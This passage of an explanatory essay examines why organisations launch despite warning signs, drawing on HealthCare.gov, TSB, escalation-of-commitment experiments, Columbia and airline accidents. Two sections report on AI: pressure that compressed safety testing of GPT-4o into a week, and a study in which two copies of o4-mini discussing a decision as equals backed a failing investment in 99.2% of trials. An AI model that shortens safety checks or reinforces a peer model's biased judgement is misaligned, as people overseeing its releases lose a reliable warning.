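# Why organisations go ahead with planned releases despite warning signs

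## What it means to go ahead despite a warning

Organisations that build software, aircraft, medicines or banking systems usually set a launch date before they can know whether the product will be ready. Evidence that it is not ready may turn up before that date, and sometimes the launch goes ahead anyway. Psychologists, accident investigators and management researchers have long studied why. The same question now arises for companies that release AI models.

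HealthCare.gov, which opened on 1 October 2013, is a well-documented case of a release that went ahead despite warnings. The US government built the website so that people in 36 states could buy health insurance under the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health reform. The agency in charge, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), received 18 detailed written warnings about the project between July 2011 and July 2013. On 24 September 2013 its chief information security officer objected that the main system lacked security testing, and three days later the head of the agency signed an interim approval. Outages began within two hours of the opening, and six people managed to choose an insurance plan on the first day. The health department's inspector general interviewed 86 officials, staff and contractors for the case study *HealthCare.gov* (HHS OIG, 2016) and found that CMS leaders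 had never formally discussed moving the opening date.

A release decision is the choice to launch a product as planned, delay it, restrict it or drop it. CMS restricted its launch by postponing the Spanish-language site and the site for small businesses, but kept the date for the rest. A warning sign is evidence available before the decision that the product may fail or cause harm. For example, in July CMS staff found 105 defects in a fairly simple account-creation tool a week after it was due. The outages of 1 October do not count as a warning sign because they came after the decision.

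Plan continuation error, a term from aviation research, means keeping to the original plan when available cues show that conditions have changed. Escalation of commitment means putting more into a course of action after learning that it is going badly. Two months before the launch, CMS moved 60 extra staff onto a project that had employed 51. This fits the definition of escalation, though it may still have been sensible. Sunk cost is money, time or effort that has been spent and cannot be recovered. Production pressure is pressure from schedules, revenue or rivals to keep output moving. It affected CGI Federal, the main contractor, which never asked for a delay because the White House had publicly promised 1 October and the company assumed that CMS would refuse.

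### From the date to the rollback

In most large releases, someone sets a date, often before the product is clearly defined. CMS set its date in 2012 and was still changing the site's requirements well into 2013.

Teams then test the separate parts, followed by the whole system. End-to-end tests take a pretend customer through every function in order, load tests measure how many people the system can serve at once, and security tests check for ways to break in. CMS never completed a full end-to-end test, because the parts arrived too late. A limited load test five days before the launch showed that the site could serve far fewer people than planned, and CMS asked a supplier to double the computing capacity in 72 hours.

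At the review, people compare the results with criteria for going live. A stopping rule is a binding criterion, a condition set in advance that halts the release. The review also depends on the burden of proof, which determines whether those who want to release or those who want to wait must make their case. Some organisations settle neither. In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform and left up to 1.9 million of them unable to bank online, as BBC News reported in *TSB lacked common sense before IT meltdown, says report*. In a paper written for the bank's board within days of the failure, IBM (2018) reported no evidence that TSB had applied a rigorous set of go-live criteria, but presented its findings as very early hypotheses.

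Approval records who decided to go ahead. For US government systems, a senior official signs an Authorization to Operate and so accepts the risk on the organisation's behalf. At CMS, the chief information officer normally signed authorizations lasting one to three years. After the security officer objected, the head of the agency signed instead, and the release date did not change. This authorization lasted six months, on condition that staff finish the security tests and monitor the system in the meantime.

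A staged launch limits how many people use a product before its faults are found. In one bank migration that IBM described, the new platform opened first to members of the project, then to staff, then to chosen groups of customers. HealthCare.gov, by contrast, opened to everyone at once. Software companies often add an A/B test, in which they give some users the new version and others the old, and compare the responses. The last safeguard is rollback, a return to the earlier version, which OpenAI used for its GPT-4o update of April 2025. Rollback works only where an earlier version exists, and it does not undo harm that users have already suffered.

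### Why a bad outcome does not prove a bad decision

The failure of HealthCare.gov is weak evidence that CMS decided badly. Orasanu and Martin (1998), in *Errors in Aviation Decision Making*, explain why a bad outcome doesn't prove a bad decision. In dangerous winds, one aircraft may land safely and the next may not, though both crews made the same choice. Backup systems can prevent harm after a poor decision, and bad luck can cause it after a good one. They add in a note that nobody knows how often pilots carry on in very similar circumstances and come to no harm. Research on failed launches has the same gap, because people rarely investigate launches that went well.

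Knowing how things turned out can distort judgment in two ways. Hindsight bias is the tendency to think a known outcome was more likely than it seemed beforehand. Outcome bias is the tendency to rate a decision by a result that the decision-makers could not have known. It can appear even when the person judging knows exactly what the odds were. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, set out to isolate outcome bias.

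Twenty students at the University of Pennsylvania rated decisions in 15 medical cases, on a scale from 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite would be inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one case, a man of 55 has chest pain that keeps him from working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation itself. His physician decides to go ahead. Each student read two versions, placed well apart in the list, one in which the operation succeeded and one in which the man died. The decision and the risk were the same in both, but the average rating was 0.85 after the success and −0.05 after the death. Across all the matched cases, the gap was 0.70 points. The experimenters asked the last eight students whether outcomes should count in such ratings. Seven said no, but they too rated decisions more favourably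 when the outcome was good.

Twenty students is a small sample, and some of them remembered their earlier answer and repeated it. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) therefore repeated the heart case in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* with 692 people online, each of whom read only one version. The average rating was 1.78 after success and 0.68 after failure. Unlike the students, most of these participants thought outcomes should count. Among the 44 who thought outcomes should not count, the average was still higher after success (1.71) than after failure (0.96). Neither experiment included a version without an outcome, so it is unclear whether success raises ratings, failure lowers them, or both.

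The evidence for hindsight bias is weaker. Fischhoff, in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003), gave students a short account of a British campaign against the Gurkas of Nepal in 1814 and asked them to estimate the probability of four possible endings. Students who did not know the ending put a British victory at 33.8% on average. Those who read that the British had won put it at 57.2%. Fischhoff ran six such tests, and in all 24 comparisons, being told an ending raised the probability people gave it, by 10.8 percentage points on average. FORRT's catalogue of replications lists one successful replication and two failed ones in its entry *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*. A later experiment, *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, suggests that people can partly correct for the bias. Participants who knew the outcome gave it a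 probability of 58.85% on average, and 49.22% when the instructions told them to judge from foresight.

Baron and Hershey allow that people who do not know what a decision-maker knew may reasonably treat a disaster as some evidence that the danger was visible beforehand. The more they learn about what the decision-maker knew, the less the outcome adds. How much the crash of HealthCare.gov should count against CMS therefore depends on how much else is known about what its officials saw and thought before 1 October.

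### Four explanations for going ahead

Although much is known about the project, HHS OIG acknowledges that it is "not clear why" senior leaders failed to grasp its state. The available evidence could support four explanations, which call for different remedies.

Perhaps the decision-makers misread the evidence and believed that the product was ready or nearly so. One outside firm's reviews of HealthCare.gov went only to technical staff, while McKinsey's recommendations went only to senior officials. Some staff thought the law required the site to open on 1 October, but it required only that insurance cover begin by 1 January 2014. TSB's board similarly said, in a statement in Finextra's *TSB and Banco Sabadell slammed in meltdown post-mortem*, that the information before it had not suggested such an effect on customers. According to QA Financial, the system had more than 2,000 testing defects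 when it went live, and the board had heard of about 800. That partly excuses the board, but the law firm that investigated the failure concluded that the board should have challenged the managers harder, as Williams (2019) reported in *The Independent*.

Another possibility is that the right people received the evidence but gave it too little weight. This is biased judgment, which takes several forms besides plan continuation error. Normalization of deviance is the gradual acceptance of a known departure from a safety standard because nothing has yet gone wrong. People often apply the idea to the 1986 launch of the space shuttle Challenger. Groupthink is Irving Janis's name for a close group's tendency to put agreement ahead of examining alternatives. Social proof means taking what others do as evidence of what is right or safe. At CMS, bad reports became so common that they stopped alarming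 anyone, and one official described colleagues who kept "thinking and hoping that the next thing will solve more issues". HHS OIG calls this pattern path dependency, which it uses to mean much the same as plan continuation error.

Going ahead can also be a reasonable gamble, because a launch with known faults can be the right choice if waiting would do enough harm. Officials at CMS could have argued this. People needed insurance, and the agency had fixed problems after launch before, with the Medicare drug benefit known as Part D. Some staff also feared that a missed date would help those in Congress who wanted to repeal the law. The site could handle heavy use within two months, and 5.4 million people had chosen a plan by the end of the first enrolment period, though neither the crash nor the recovery proves whether the decision was reasonable. But a gamble involves weighing the alternative,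 and CMS leaders never formally did so. The Part D precedent was also less reassuring than it sounded, because that website missed its date several times and opened three weeks late.

Finally, decision-makers may see the risk clearly, reason soundly and go ahead because other people would bear the harm. CGI Federal's contract covered its costs and paid a fixed fee, and some CMS staff wrote to each other that the company "needed to have more skin on the line". This explanation fits the contractor better than the agency's leaders, who had a great deal to lose from a public failure. It is only one possible explanation even for the contractor, whose managers later said they had stayed silent out of respect for the chain of command.

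More than one of these explanations can apply to the same launch, because many people are involved in the decision. An engineer may soften a report out of optimism, a supplier may leave it uncorrected out of self-interest, and the board may then misread it.

Distinguishing between the explanations requires documents written before the launch. The distribution lists and versions of each warning show whether the decision-makers had the evidence. If they did, the best sign of a deliberate gamble is a written comparison of launching and waiting, with rough odds and costs. Outsiders can check whether those estimates were reasonable. Bias tends to show up as shifting standards. For example, a test result that would have stopped the project in spring becomes acceptable in September, though the test has not changed. Contracts, bonus terms and liability clauses show who stood to lose money.

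Bias and self-interest are hard to tell apart because either can lead to a launch that a disinterested person would have refused. One approach is to give the records of the decision, with the outcome removed, to experienced people who have no stake in it. If they would also have launched, neither bias nor self-interest is needed to explain the decision. If they would have waited, the next question is whether the deciders stood to gain on balance from launching, leaving aside other people's losses. Often no adequate records exist. Healthcare Dive reported that when the inspector general audited 20 of the 62 HealthCare.gov contracts, it found that CMS had not properly documented its management decisions.

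### When waiting is worth its cost

To call a gamble reasonable one needs a standard, and a simple one uses four quantities. Let p be the chance that the warning is real, d the chance that a delay would find and fix the fault if it is there, H the harm avoided by fixing it, and C the cost of the delay. Releasing now carries an expected harm of p × H. Delaying costs C for certain and leaves the harm from faults that the delay fails to fix, p × (1 − d) × H. Delay is the cheaper course when

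p × d × H > C.

A hypothetical company has a product due for release next week. A tester has reported a possible fault, and the company thinks there is a 5% chance that it is real. Delaying the release by a month would cost $8m and give the company a 60% chance of finding and fixing a real fault, which would otherwise cause $400m of harm. The expected benefit of waiting is 0.05 × 0.6 × $400m = $12m. That exceeds the $8m cost, so the company should delay, even though the warning is probably false.

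Now suppose the company would pay only $100m, a quarter of the harm, while customers and strangers would bear the rest. Waiting would then be worth $3m to the company but would still cost it $8m.

| | All harm counted | Company's share only |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm if it releases now | $20m | $5m |
| Cost of delay plus expected remaining harm | $8m + $8m = $16m | $8m + $2m = $10m |
| Cheaper course | Delay | Release |

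Releasing is in this company's interest even if nobody is biased or misreads the warning. Training its managers to notice their biases would not change that, but making the company liable for more than two thirds of the harm would.

The invented case also shows that managers can learn little from a single outcome. If the company releases, nothing bad happens 95 times in 100, and its managers will probably remember the decision as sound. If it delays, it finds a real fault during the extra month 3 times in 100, and the other 97 times it appears to have wasted $8m.

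The rule does not include money already spent, so a company that has spent $10m on the product faces the same choice as one that has spent $1bn if p, d, H and C are the same for both.

To use the rule, the company has to estimate p. With the other figures fixed, the decision changes at about 3.3%, so a tester who estimates 5% and a manager who estimates 3% will disagree about whether to launch, and they may have no evidence that could settle the difference beforehand. A quick test that narrows the range can be more useful than arguing. Under the rule, a 5% chance of losing $400m also counts the same as a certain loss of $20m. That is tolerable for a company that makes many such bets and can survive losing one. The rule is a poor guide where the harm is death, the ruin of the company, or anything else that later gains cannot make up for. If the harm would be irreversible, the company has a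 further reason to wait, because it cannot always recall a product after release but can still release a delayed one next month.

The rule, as the company is likely to apply it, also leaves out what users lose by waiting. If the month's delay would cost them $6m in benefits, the full cost of waiting is $14m against a value of $12m, and releasing is better for everyone taken together. A restricted release may be better than either option. Opening the product to a tenth of its users would cut the expected harm from $20m to about $2m, if harm is proportional to the number of users, and might reveal the fault while still giving some people the benefit.

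## How a fixed date and money already spent make stopping harder

Under the delay rule, money already spent should not affect the decision, and a launch date should matter only if missing it would do harm. People who run projects often give both far more weight than that. Researchers have proposed several explanations since the 1970s, and which one is right affects whether replacing the manager would help. A new manager should do better if managers carry on to defend their own earlier choice, but may do no better if the amount already spent is what keeps them going and the new manager knows the figure.

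### Five reasons for holding to a plan

Self-justification is the wish to show that an earlier choice was right. A University of Georgia dissertation, *Effects of Personal Responsibility and Rewards on Escalation of Commitment*, traces the idea to Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding two conflicting beliefs. Here the beliefs are "I chose well" and "the project is failing". A person can try to make the first belief true by putting in more money. Only someone who made the original choice should feel this conflict.

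The sunk cost effect can occur even when a manager inherits a project, because they may still feel that stopping would waste what others have spent on it. In Schmidt and Calantone's experiment on failing new products, many managers wrote that they continued because significant money was already invested.

A delay can look like a loss when it is measured against a fixed launch date. According to prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of choice under risk, people take more chances when they see their options as losses than when they see them as gains. Once a company has promised 1 October, a month's delay feels like a certain loss, while releasing on time offers some chance of losing nothing. The same month would look like ordinary development if the company had never named a date. Staw (1981), in *The Escalation of Commitment To a Course of Action*, points out that after a setback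 people can often recover their losses by committing more, which helps to explain why the gamble attracts them.

Being close to completion also motivates people to keep going. Liang (2021), in *The goal is attainable*, traces this to experiments in the 1930s in which Clark Hull found that rats ran faster as they got closer to food. Finishing a project can gradually replace its original purpose as the goal. Managers may also hear less bad news at this stage. Meyer (2013), in *The psychology of project termination*, cites an argument by Jensen and colleagues that people increasingly conceal such news as a project approaches completion.

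Executives who have promised a date publicly also fear losing face if they delay. The laboratory evidence that an audience increases escalation is thin. The Georgia dissertation cites work by Bobocel and Meyer in which people escalated about as much after justifying a choice privately as after justifying it to others. But a broken promise can do damage, for example to customers who have rearranged their work around the date. A company is right to count that damage when it considers a delay, but not its executives' embarrassment, which harms them personally.

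### Staw's experiment and the attempts to repeat it

Barry Staw's *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976) started the experimental research. He asked 240 business students to play an executive at a company in decline. Some of them chose which of two divisions would receive $10m for research and development, while others learned that someone else had chosen. Some students then read that the chosen division had recovered five years later, and others that it had got worse. All of them then divided another $20m between the two.

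The students who had made the first choice themselves gave their division more of the new money after bad results (64.8%, or about $13.0m) than after good ones (46.0%, or about $9.2m). The pattern was weaker among students who had not made the first choice, as self-justification predicts.

Other researchers have had trouble replicating this result. Singer and Singer repeated the condition in which Staw had found the strongest effect, and their 96 participants reinvested 46% on average. In *Escalation Bias*, Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek (1993) obtained Staw's materials and changed the decision from research spending to advertising or product design. They ran seven comparisons with 365 students. On average, participants reinvested 54.1% after bad results and about 55% after good ones, and in five of the seven comparisons the difference was in the opposite direction to Staw's. FORRT's record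 of Staw's study lists two later replications. Białek and colleagues (2021), with 365 participants, found no escalation; people invested more in the more promising option. FORRT lists the other, by Schultze and Schulz-Hardt (2022), as mixed.

Liang reports that Sleesman and colleagues, in a 2012 meta-analysis, concluded that self-justification was a powerful driver of escalation and that students escalated no differently from working professionals. The second finding is useful because so many of the experiments use students. The first deserves more caution, because pooling studies cannot correct a flaw they share, and Staw's design has a serious one. Armstrong and colleagues point out that his students did not have enough information to work out which division deserved the money, so a sensible person could have argued for either. The experiment can therefore show that people treated failing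 and successful projects differently, but not that they decided wrongly.

### Money spent or work left

In a 1985 study by Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer, 60 people buying the same season tickets at a university theatre were randomly assigned to pay the full price of $15 or a discounted price of $13 or $8. In the first half of the season, those who had paid full price used 4.11 tickets on average, compared with 3.32 and 3.29 in the two discount groups. The difference faded in the second half. Because prices were assigned at random, this is good evidence that the amount paid affects behaviour, but deciding whether to attend a play is very different from deciding whether to cancel a product.

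In their best-known experiment, participants imagined running an aircraft company that had spent $9m of a $10m budget on a plane that radar could not detect. A rival had just begun selling a plane that was faster and cheaper to run. Of 48 people, 41 said they would spend the last $1m on finishing their own plane. Another 60 people read about the same rival but were not told of any earlier spending, and only 10 of them said they would put $1m into such a plane.

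This large difference may not be due to sunk cost alone, because the two groups also differed in how close the plane was to completion. For the first group $1m would finish a plane that was 90% complete, while for the second it would start one. Later researchers varied spending and progress separately. *Deciding Whether to Complete or Terminate an Unfinished Project* (Boehne and Paese, 2000) describes a series of experiments by Garland and Conlon in which nearness to completion had a substantial effect every time and sunk cost had virtually none. Keil, Mann and Rai studied real information technology projects, and the best explanation they found for escalation was a tendency to pursue completion instead of economic return, according to *Stuck in the Past* (Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin, 2006).

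This suggests that the last few weeks before a launch are the most dangerous, however much the project has cost. Full tests of the whole system also first become possible in those weeks, so the strongest warning signs tend to appear when people least want to stop.

### What helped executives to stop

In *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* (1997), William Boulding, Ruskin Morgan and Richard Staelin avoided two weaknesses of the earlier work by using senior executives instead of students and a case with a calculable answer.

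The case concerned the Quality Valve Company, which was considering an improved emissions valve for large trucks. In the version that Biyalogorsky and colleagues describe, the launch required $2.5m of new machinery, and an analyst's report gave a favourable forecast. Two years after the launch, a second report showed that the valve had won a much smaller share of the market than expected. According to the revised forecast, carrying on was worth much less than the company could get by selling the machinery.

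Between 45% and 100% of the executives in the 1997 experiments kept the product, depending on the condition. Twenty academic experts who saw only the financial information for the second decision all chose to stop. In the control group, which was the baseline for judging the decision aids, 27 of 41 managers stopped, but about a third still carried on.

Boulding, Morgan and Staelin then tried five decision aids. Giving people better information did little to reduce the bias, and neither did asking them at launch to write their own rule for when to stop, which some later ignored. Two measures worked better: committing people at launch to a rule set for them, and bringing in a new person to make the second decision. Bringing in a new person worked slightly better than the set rule. No aid brought the executives to the level of the control group.

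The weak result for self-made rules conflicts with earlier work. Meyer reports that Simonson and Staw reduced escalation most by asking people to set minimum targets in advance. The results may differ because people expected different consequences for missing a target, since a rule gives little protection if the person who set it can quietly drop it.

### New people carry on too

If a new decision-maker helps, the reason may be that the old one was defending an earlier choice. Biyalogorsky and colleagues tested this explanation using the valve case with 142 participants, about two thirds of them MBA students and the rest mid-level managers. In the scenario, some participants made the launch decision, were told that success would put them on the fast track to senior management, and then ran the product. Others only gave their opinions anonymously to a boss who made the decision, then worked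 on another project for two years before the company called them back to help reassess the valve.

According to the second report, the product's poor market share was due to a production fault that nobody could correct. The analyst had described market share as the most important factor in the product's success. Even so, 68 of the 130 people in the final analysis (52%) kept the product.

Participants who had started out optimistic read the new evidence too favourably, whether or not they had made the launch decision. They rated the disappointing market share higher than the report warranted. They also gave less weight to factors that had turned out badly, although nothing in the report suggested that the importance of those factors had changed. Biyalogorsky and colleagues concluded that this stubborn optimism was the main cause of escalation, and that escalation did not require personal involvement.

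The second half of that conclusion is sound, but their figures do not rule out self-justification as a further cause. People who had made the launch decision themselves had roughly twice the odds of continuing. When the analysis allowed for people's beliefs about the product, the estimate fell only from 0.85 to 0.80 on the scale they used. It also became less certain and was no longer statistically significant, but with about 126 people in the analysis, this is weak evidence that the effect is zero.

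Real-world examples also suggest that replacing people only partly solves the problem. McNamara, Moon and Bromiley found that changing the officer in charge of a bank's deteriorating commercial loans reduced escalation but did not eliminate it. In *Vicarious Entrapment* (2009), Gunia, Sivanathan and Galinsky cite President Lyndon Johnson, who inherited a commitment of 16,000 troops in Vietnam from John Kennedy. The number had reached 537,000 near the end of Johnson's administration, though the researchers acknowledge that many political forces contributed to the increase.

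Liang found that a new decision-maker and a stopping rule can work against each other. MBA students read a version of the valve case in which the product's market share had fallen to 23.75%. Half also learned that the company required at least 25%. In a second version, the share was 9.5% and the required minimum was 10%. The table gives the percentage who kept the product.

| | Minimum set, narrowly missed | No minimum |
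|---|---|---|
| Share 23.75%, had launched the product | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Share 23.75%, had inherited it | 68.8% | 35.5% |
| Share 9.5%, had launched the product | 65% | 60% |
| Share 9.5%, had inherited it | 56% | 25% |

When no minimum was set, people who had inherited the product were much more willing to drop it than those who hadn't, but setting a minimum removed most of that difference. Liang attributes this to the minimum becoming a target in its own right, which made a product that had almost reached it seem worth saving. A product that passes 94% of its tests when it needs to pass 95% is in the same position. The groups were small, with about 30 people each in the first version. The students were also free to ignore the rule, so the result may apply more to unenforced thresholds than to stopping rules in general.

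How people first approve a project may also matter. In *Do We Really Need to Change the Decision Maker?*, Boulding, Guha and Staelin (2017) gave participants initial information framed as a real option, which treats an investment as buying the right, but not the obligation, to continue later. When bad news came as they reassessed the project, those who had made the first decision saw it as more negative and more important, and they escalated their commitment less than newcomers did. In that setting, it was better to keep the same person in charge. A company could apply this by approving a launch date provisionally and naming the test result that will decide whether it stands.

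All of these experiments concern dropping a product that is already on sale. Managers may find it easier to postpone a launch, which is a smaller step because the team keeps its project. But they may also find it easier to refuse a postponement, because a product that has not launched has no poor sales figures.

### When carrying on is reasonable

Persistence can be rational when information is poor or stopping is expensive. Staw's design cannot show that persistence is an error, because participants had too little information to tell which division would do better. Backing the one that had just received $10m was defensible, since research takes time to pay off. Many participants noticed the lack of information. In the last experiment that Armstrong and colleagues ran, 78 of 127 students said afterwards that they would have liked more.

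Meyer asked 482 people with experience of projects about one that was expected to cost $25m and earn a 30% return, but was running late and would now cost $33.5m. The amount already spent varied between versions of the question. Overall, 308 people (64%) chose to continue. Meyer considers this clearly wrong because the finished project would lose money overall. But his calculation includes the money already spent, which is the mistake he was studying and one that researchers can easily make themselves.

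The answer changes if the company considers only future costs and returns. With a 30% return on $25m, the finished project should bring in $32.5m, if the delay does not reduce its value. To finish it, the company must pay the remaining costs and give up what it could recover by stopping.

| Already spent | Still to pay | Recoverable by stopping | Gain from finishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5m | $28.5m | $2.5m | $1.5m |
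| $15m | $18.5m | $7.5m | $6.5m |
| $27.5m | $6m | $14m | $12.5m |

Finishing is better than stopping in every row, and the advantage grows as the project nears its end. But if the company had other projects that returned 30%, it should stop in the first row, where finishing earns only about 5% on the money it ties up, and finish in the last, where it earns over 60%. The tendency to finish a nearly complete project is therefore partly reasonable, because the remaining work costs little and the whole benefit is still to come. Finishing Arkes and Blumer's plane is harder to defend, because a better rival was already on sale.

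The valve experiments are much stronger evidence. Participants knew that stopping would bring in more cash than the expected value of continuing. The cash was also guaranteed, so caution about risk was a reason to stop. Protecting their careers could explain why those on the fast track continued, since this would be rational for them even though it was bad for the company, but it does not explain the choices of people who had inherited the product with no such stake. Participants may also have distrusted the analyst's forecast, as managers sometimes do with good reason, but such doubts did not prevent the 20 academics who saw the same figures from acting on it.

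The best evidence therefore suggests that people tend to hold on to a favourable first impression after the figures have worsened, and to want to finish what is nearly finished. It does not support the broader popular claim that people reliably spend more on a failing project because they have already spent money on it.

### Columbia and the date of February 2004

In the valve case, the bad news comes in a report, but in a real project someone often has to look for it, and a fixed date can make the search unwelcome. The board that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Columbia described such a situation in its August 2003 report.

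NASA had committed to launching Node 2, a connecting module that would complete the American core of the International Space Station, on 19 February 2004. The station had run far over budget, and the agency's leaders saw the date as a test of whether the White House and Congress could trust them. Managers received a screensaver that counted down to it. Several shuttle flights had to take place first, so a delay to any one could threaten the date.

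In October 2002, a piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank during the launch of the shuttle Atlantis and dented part of a booster rocket. The foam came from the bipod ramp, near the struts that join the tank to the shuttle. NASA had classified earlier known losses of foam from this spot as in-flight anomalies, which engineers had to resolve, or justify flying with, before the next launch. This time managers instead assigned an "action" to find the cause, with a deadline after the next launch. They later extended the deadline past Columbia's flight, so two more shuttles took off before the answer was due.

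Columbia launched on 16 January 2003. About 82 seconds later, foam from the same part of the tank struck its left wing. Engineers could not judge the damage from the launch film, and staff at NASA and its main shuttle contractor made three separate requests for images of the shuttle in orbit, which the Defense Department might have been able to supply. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, asked who had a formal requirement for the pictures, found no one, and had the request cancelled on 22 January. The engineers completed their analysis without images. Columbia broke up while returning to Earth on 1 February, and all seven astronauts died.

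The board found that the commitment to February 2004 had influenced many decisions in the months before the flight and may well have affected how managers handled both foam strikes. The link is more direct for the classification, because declaring an anomaly could have held up the next launch. It is harder to establish for the images, because Columbia was already in orbit on a scientific mission, although a finding of serious damage would have put later flights in doubt. Regardless of the date, managers also thought the danger was lower because NASA had seen many foam strikes that did no serious harm.

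The pictures would have been a fairly easy way to find out whether the warning was real. The managers turned them down, which is a different failure from seeing bad results and carrying on.

### GPT-4o and shorter safety tests

According to press accounts, OpenAI also set the launch date for GPT-4o, a model that works with text, images and speech, before it had the test results. It released the model on 13 May 2024. That July, the Washington Post reported that members of the company's safety team had felt pressured to rush tests for catastrophic risks to meet the date, and had squeezed them into a single week. One person told the newspaper that OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release.

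An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had not cut corners on safety, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the testing group said that a week had been enough, though the timing was tight and the company was rethinking its approach. The critics and this defender were all anonymous, and none of them described managers overruling a dangerous result. The critics were complaining about production pressure. A week leaves less time for a warning sign to appear, and a planned party makes it more awkward to report one.

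In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to assess new models, compared with months for GPT-4. OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them, and had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. When it revised its safety framework that month, it described a growing set of automated evaluations that would let it keep up with more frequent releases. These accounts from 2025 are not evidence of how OpenAI tests its models today.

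Automation can shorten testing without making it worse. In an hour, a program can run a set of questions that would take people weeks. But it can only test for dangers that someone thought to include in the set. The Financial Times quoted a GPT-4 tester who said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into the work.

### Escalation in language models

AI companies also use language models to help assess other models, so it matters whether language models escalate their commitment as people do. Barkett, Long and Kröger tested this in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (2025) by running 6,500 trials based on Staw's case with o4-mini, which OpenAI released in April 2025.

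When the model made both investment decisions alone, it did the opposite of what Staw's students had done. It gave the division it had chosen earlier an average of $4.65m of the new $20m after bad results and $14.41m after good results. A failing division received slightly more, $5.18m, when a predecessor had chosen it. In a second set of trials, the model advised a vice-president who wanted to put more money into the failing division, and it rejected the plan all 500 times.

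In the third study, the result changed when two copies of the model exchanged three rounds of messages before deciding. They escalated in 46.2% of trials when one played a vice-president with the final say and the other an assistant, and in 99.2% when they were equals who had to decide jointly.

In the last study, Barkett and colleagues had the model play a finance executive under personal and professional pressure. The executive had championed a division for more than 20 years, held stock options tied to its performance, was going through a divorce and had a child's college fees to pay. The model gave the failing division an average of 68.95% of a $50m budget and favoured it in 97.45% of trials.

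The fourth study is weak evidence of bias in the model, because an executive with those stock options has a selfish reason to support the division, and a model that plays the part well will support it too. The trials also applied every pressure at once, so they cannot separate the effect of pride from that of money. The good results of the first study need some caution because Staw's experiment is famous and Barkett and colleagues kept its original dates of 1967 and 1972, so the model may have recognised the case from its training data. When results were good in the advisory trials, the model usually endorsed a plan to move money away from the successful division, which is hard to describe as sound judgment about costs and benefits.

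The contrast between equals and a hierarchy is more useful because the investment task was the same in both. The evidence comes from a single model and an invented business problem, so the 99.2% figure may not carry over to a review of safety tests. A company that wants a second opinion from another copy of its model could check for the effect by giving the same test results to one copy alone and to two copies in discussion, then comparing how often each arrangement recommends a delay.

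## How pilots read warnings as they near their destination

In the business experiments, managers got bad news in a written report, with the figures already worked out. Pilots have to piece it together from the sky, the radar screen and the radio, often while busy flying. Aviation research therefore covers how people notice that conditions have changed before they decide what to do, a step the valve experiments mostly skipped.

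The research draws on three kinds of evidence. Accident reports describe in detail what a crew saw and said, but only for flights that went wrong. Flight tracks also cover flights that landed safely, but don't show what the pilots were thinking. In a simulator, researchers can choose who meets bad weather and when, but nobody's life is at risk.

### Crashes in which the crew carried on

In 1994 the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) analysed 37 air accidents in which the crew's behaviour was a cause. Tactical decision errors, which are poor choices during a flight rather than slips in carrying out a good one, contributed to 25 of them. According to *Risk Perception* (Orasanu, Fischer and Davison, 2002), about three-quarters of these errors were plan continuation errors, and most happened during the approach and landing.

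One example is the 1999 crash of American Airlines Flight 1420, among the 19 airline accidents that Dismukes, Berman and Loukopoulos studied for NASA. *Pressing the Approach*, a 2006 article by Berman and Dismukes for the Flight Safety Foundation, summarises the study. *Human Error or System Error*, a 2009 talk by Dismukes, follows the Flight 1420 crew's decisions almost minute by minute.

The flight left Dallas for Little Rock, Arkansas, at 22:40 on 1 June, more than two hours late. The airline's dispatcher told the crew that there were thunderstorms to the left and right but Little Rock was clear, and suggested that they hurry. The crew judged from their radar that the storms were about 15 miles from the airport and that they had time to land.

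Controllers then gave the crew a series of worsening wind reports. One alert at 23:39 contained nine pieces of information. The crew switched to a runway that suited the wind better, but the route to it pointed their radar away from the airport for seven minutes. At 23:44 they lost sight of the airport and asked for an instrument approach, which took them deeper into the storm. Three minutes later the first officer repeated a wind report incorrectly, and the controller didn't notice. Wind at the incorrect figures would have been within the aircraft's limits. The crew also forgot to arm the spoilers, wing panels that help an aircraft to brake after landing. At 23:50 they landed, ran off the runway and hit a structure at the far end. Eleven people died, including the captain.

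During the approach, the crew discussed whether the wind was within the legal limits for landing. According to Dismukes, they never discussed abandoning the approach.

Orasanu and Martin drew on the NTSB's cases to propose four factors that might lead a crew to carry on. One is ambiguity. Weather can deteriorate gradually, and a pilot may not realise how bad it has become. Unclear signs also make a change of plan harder to defend, because the captain must justify the cost of diverting to another airport. Crews are usually in what Orasanu and Martin call a "go" frame of mind, and need substantial evidence to change a plan that is under way. Anyone reading all the Little Rock reports together afterwards could easily tell that the storm had reached the airport, but the crew received them one at a time.

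Crews may also underestimate the risk, especially if they have done something similar and landed safely. Airline pilots commonly weave between storms, and it usually works.

A third factor is conflict between goals. Airlines want safe flights, but they also want to save fuel and arrive on time. When Orasanu and colleagues asked pilots at a large US airline what came to mind when they thought about risk, 79% of the answers concerned physical safety. But the same pilots reported that risks to productivity, money and their careers came up more often in their routine decisions, so they get more practice weighing those risks than physical ones.

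Finally, a crew may not think through the consequences of carrying on, because doing so takes attention and they have little to spare just before landing. Dismukes, Goldsmith and Kochan (2015), in *Effects of Acute Stress on Aircrew Performance*, identified 212 errors in 12 airline accidents and argued that stress had made such errors more likely, because anxiety disrupts attention and working memory. They acknowledge that they could not separate the effects of stress from those of heavy workload, time pressure and uncertainty. The Little Rock crew faced all of these and had been awake for more than 16 hours.

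Orasanu and Martin present the four factors as hypotheses. All four seem to fit Flight 1420, but that is weak support, because an analyst who knows about the crash can find signs of almost any of them. For example, the crew's late departure may have made them hurry, but they might have flown the same approach if they had left on time.

### What accident reports leave out

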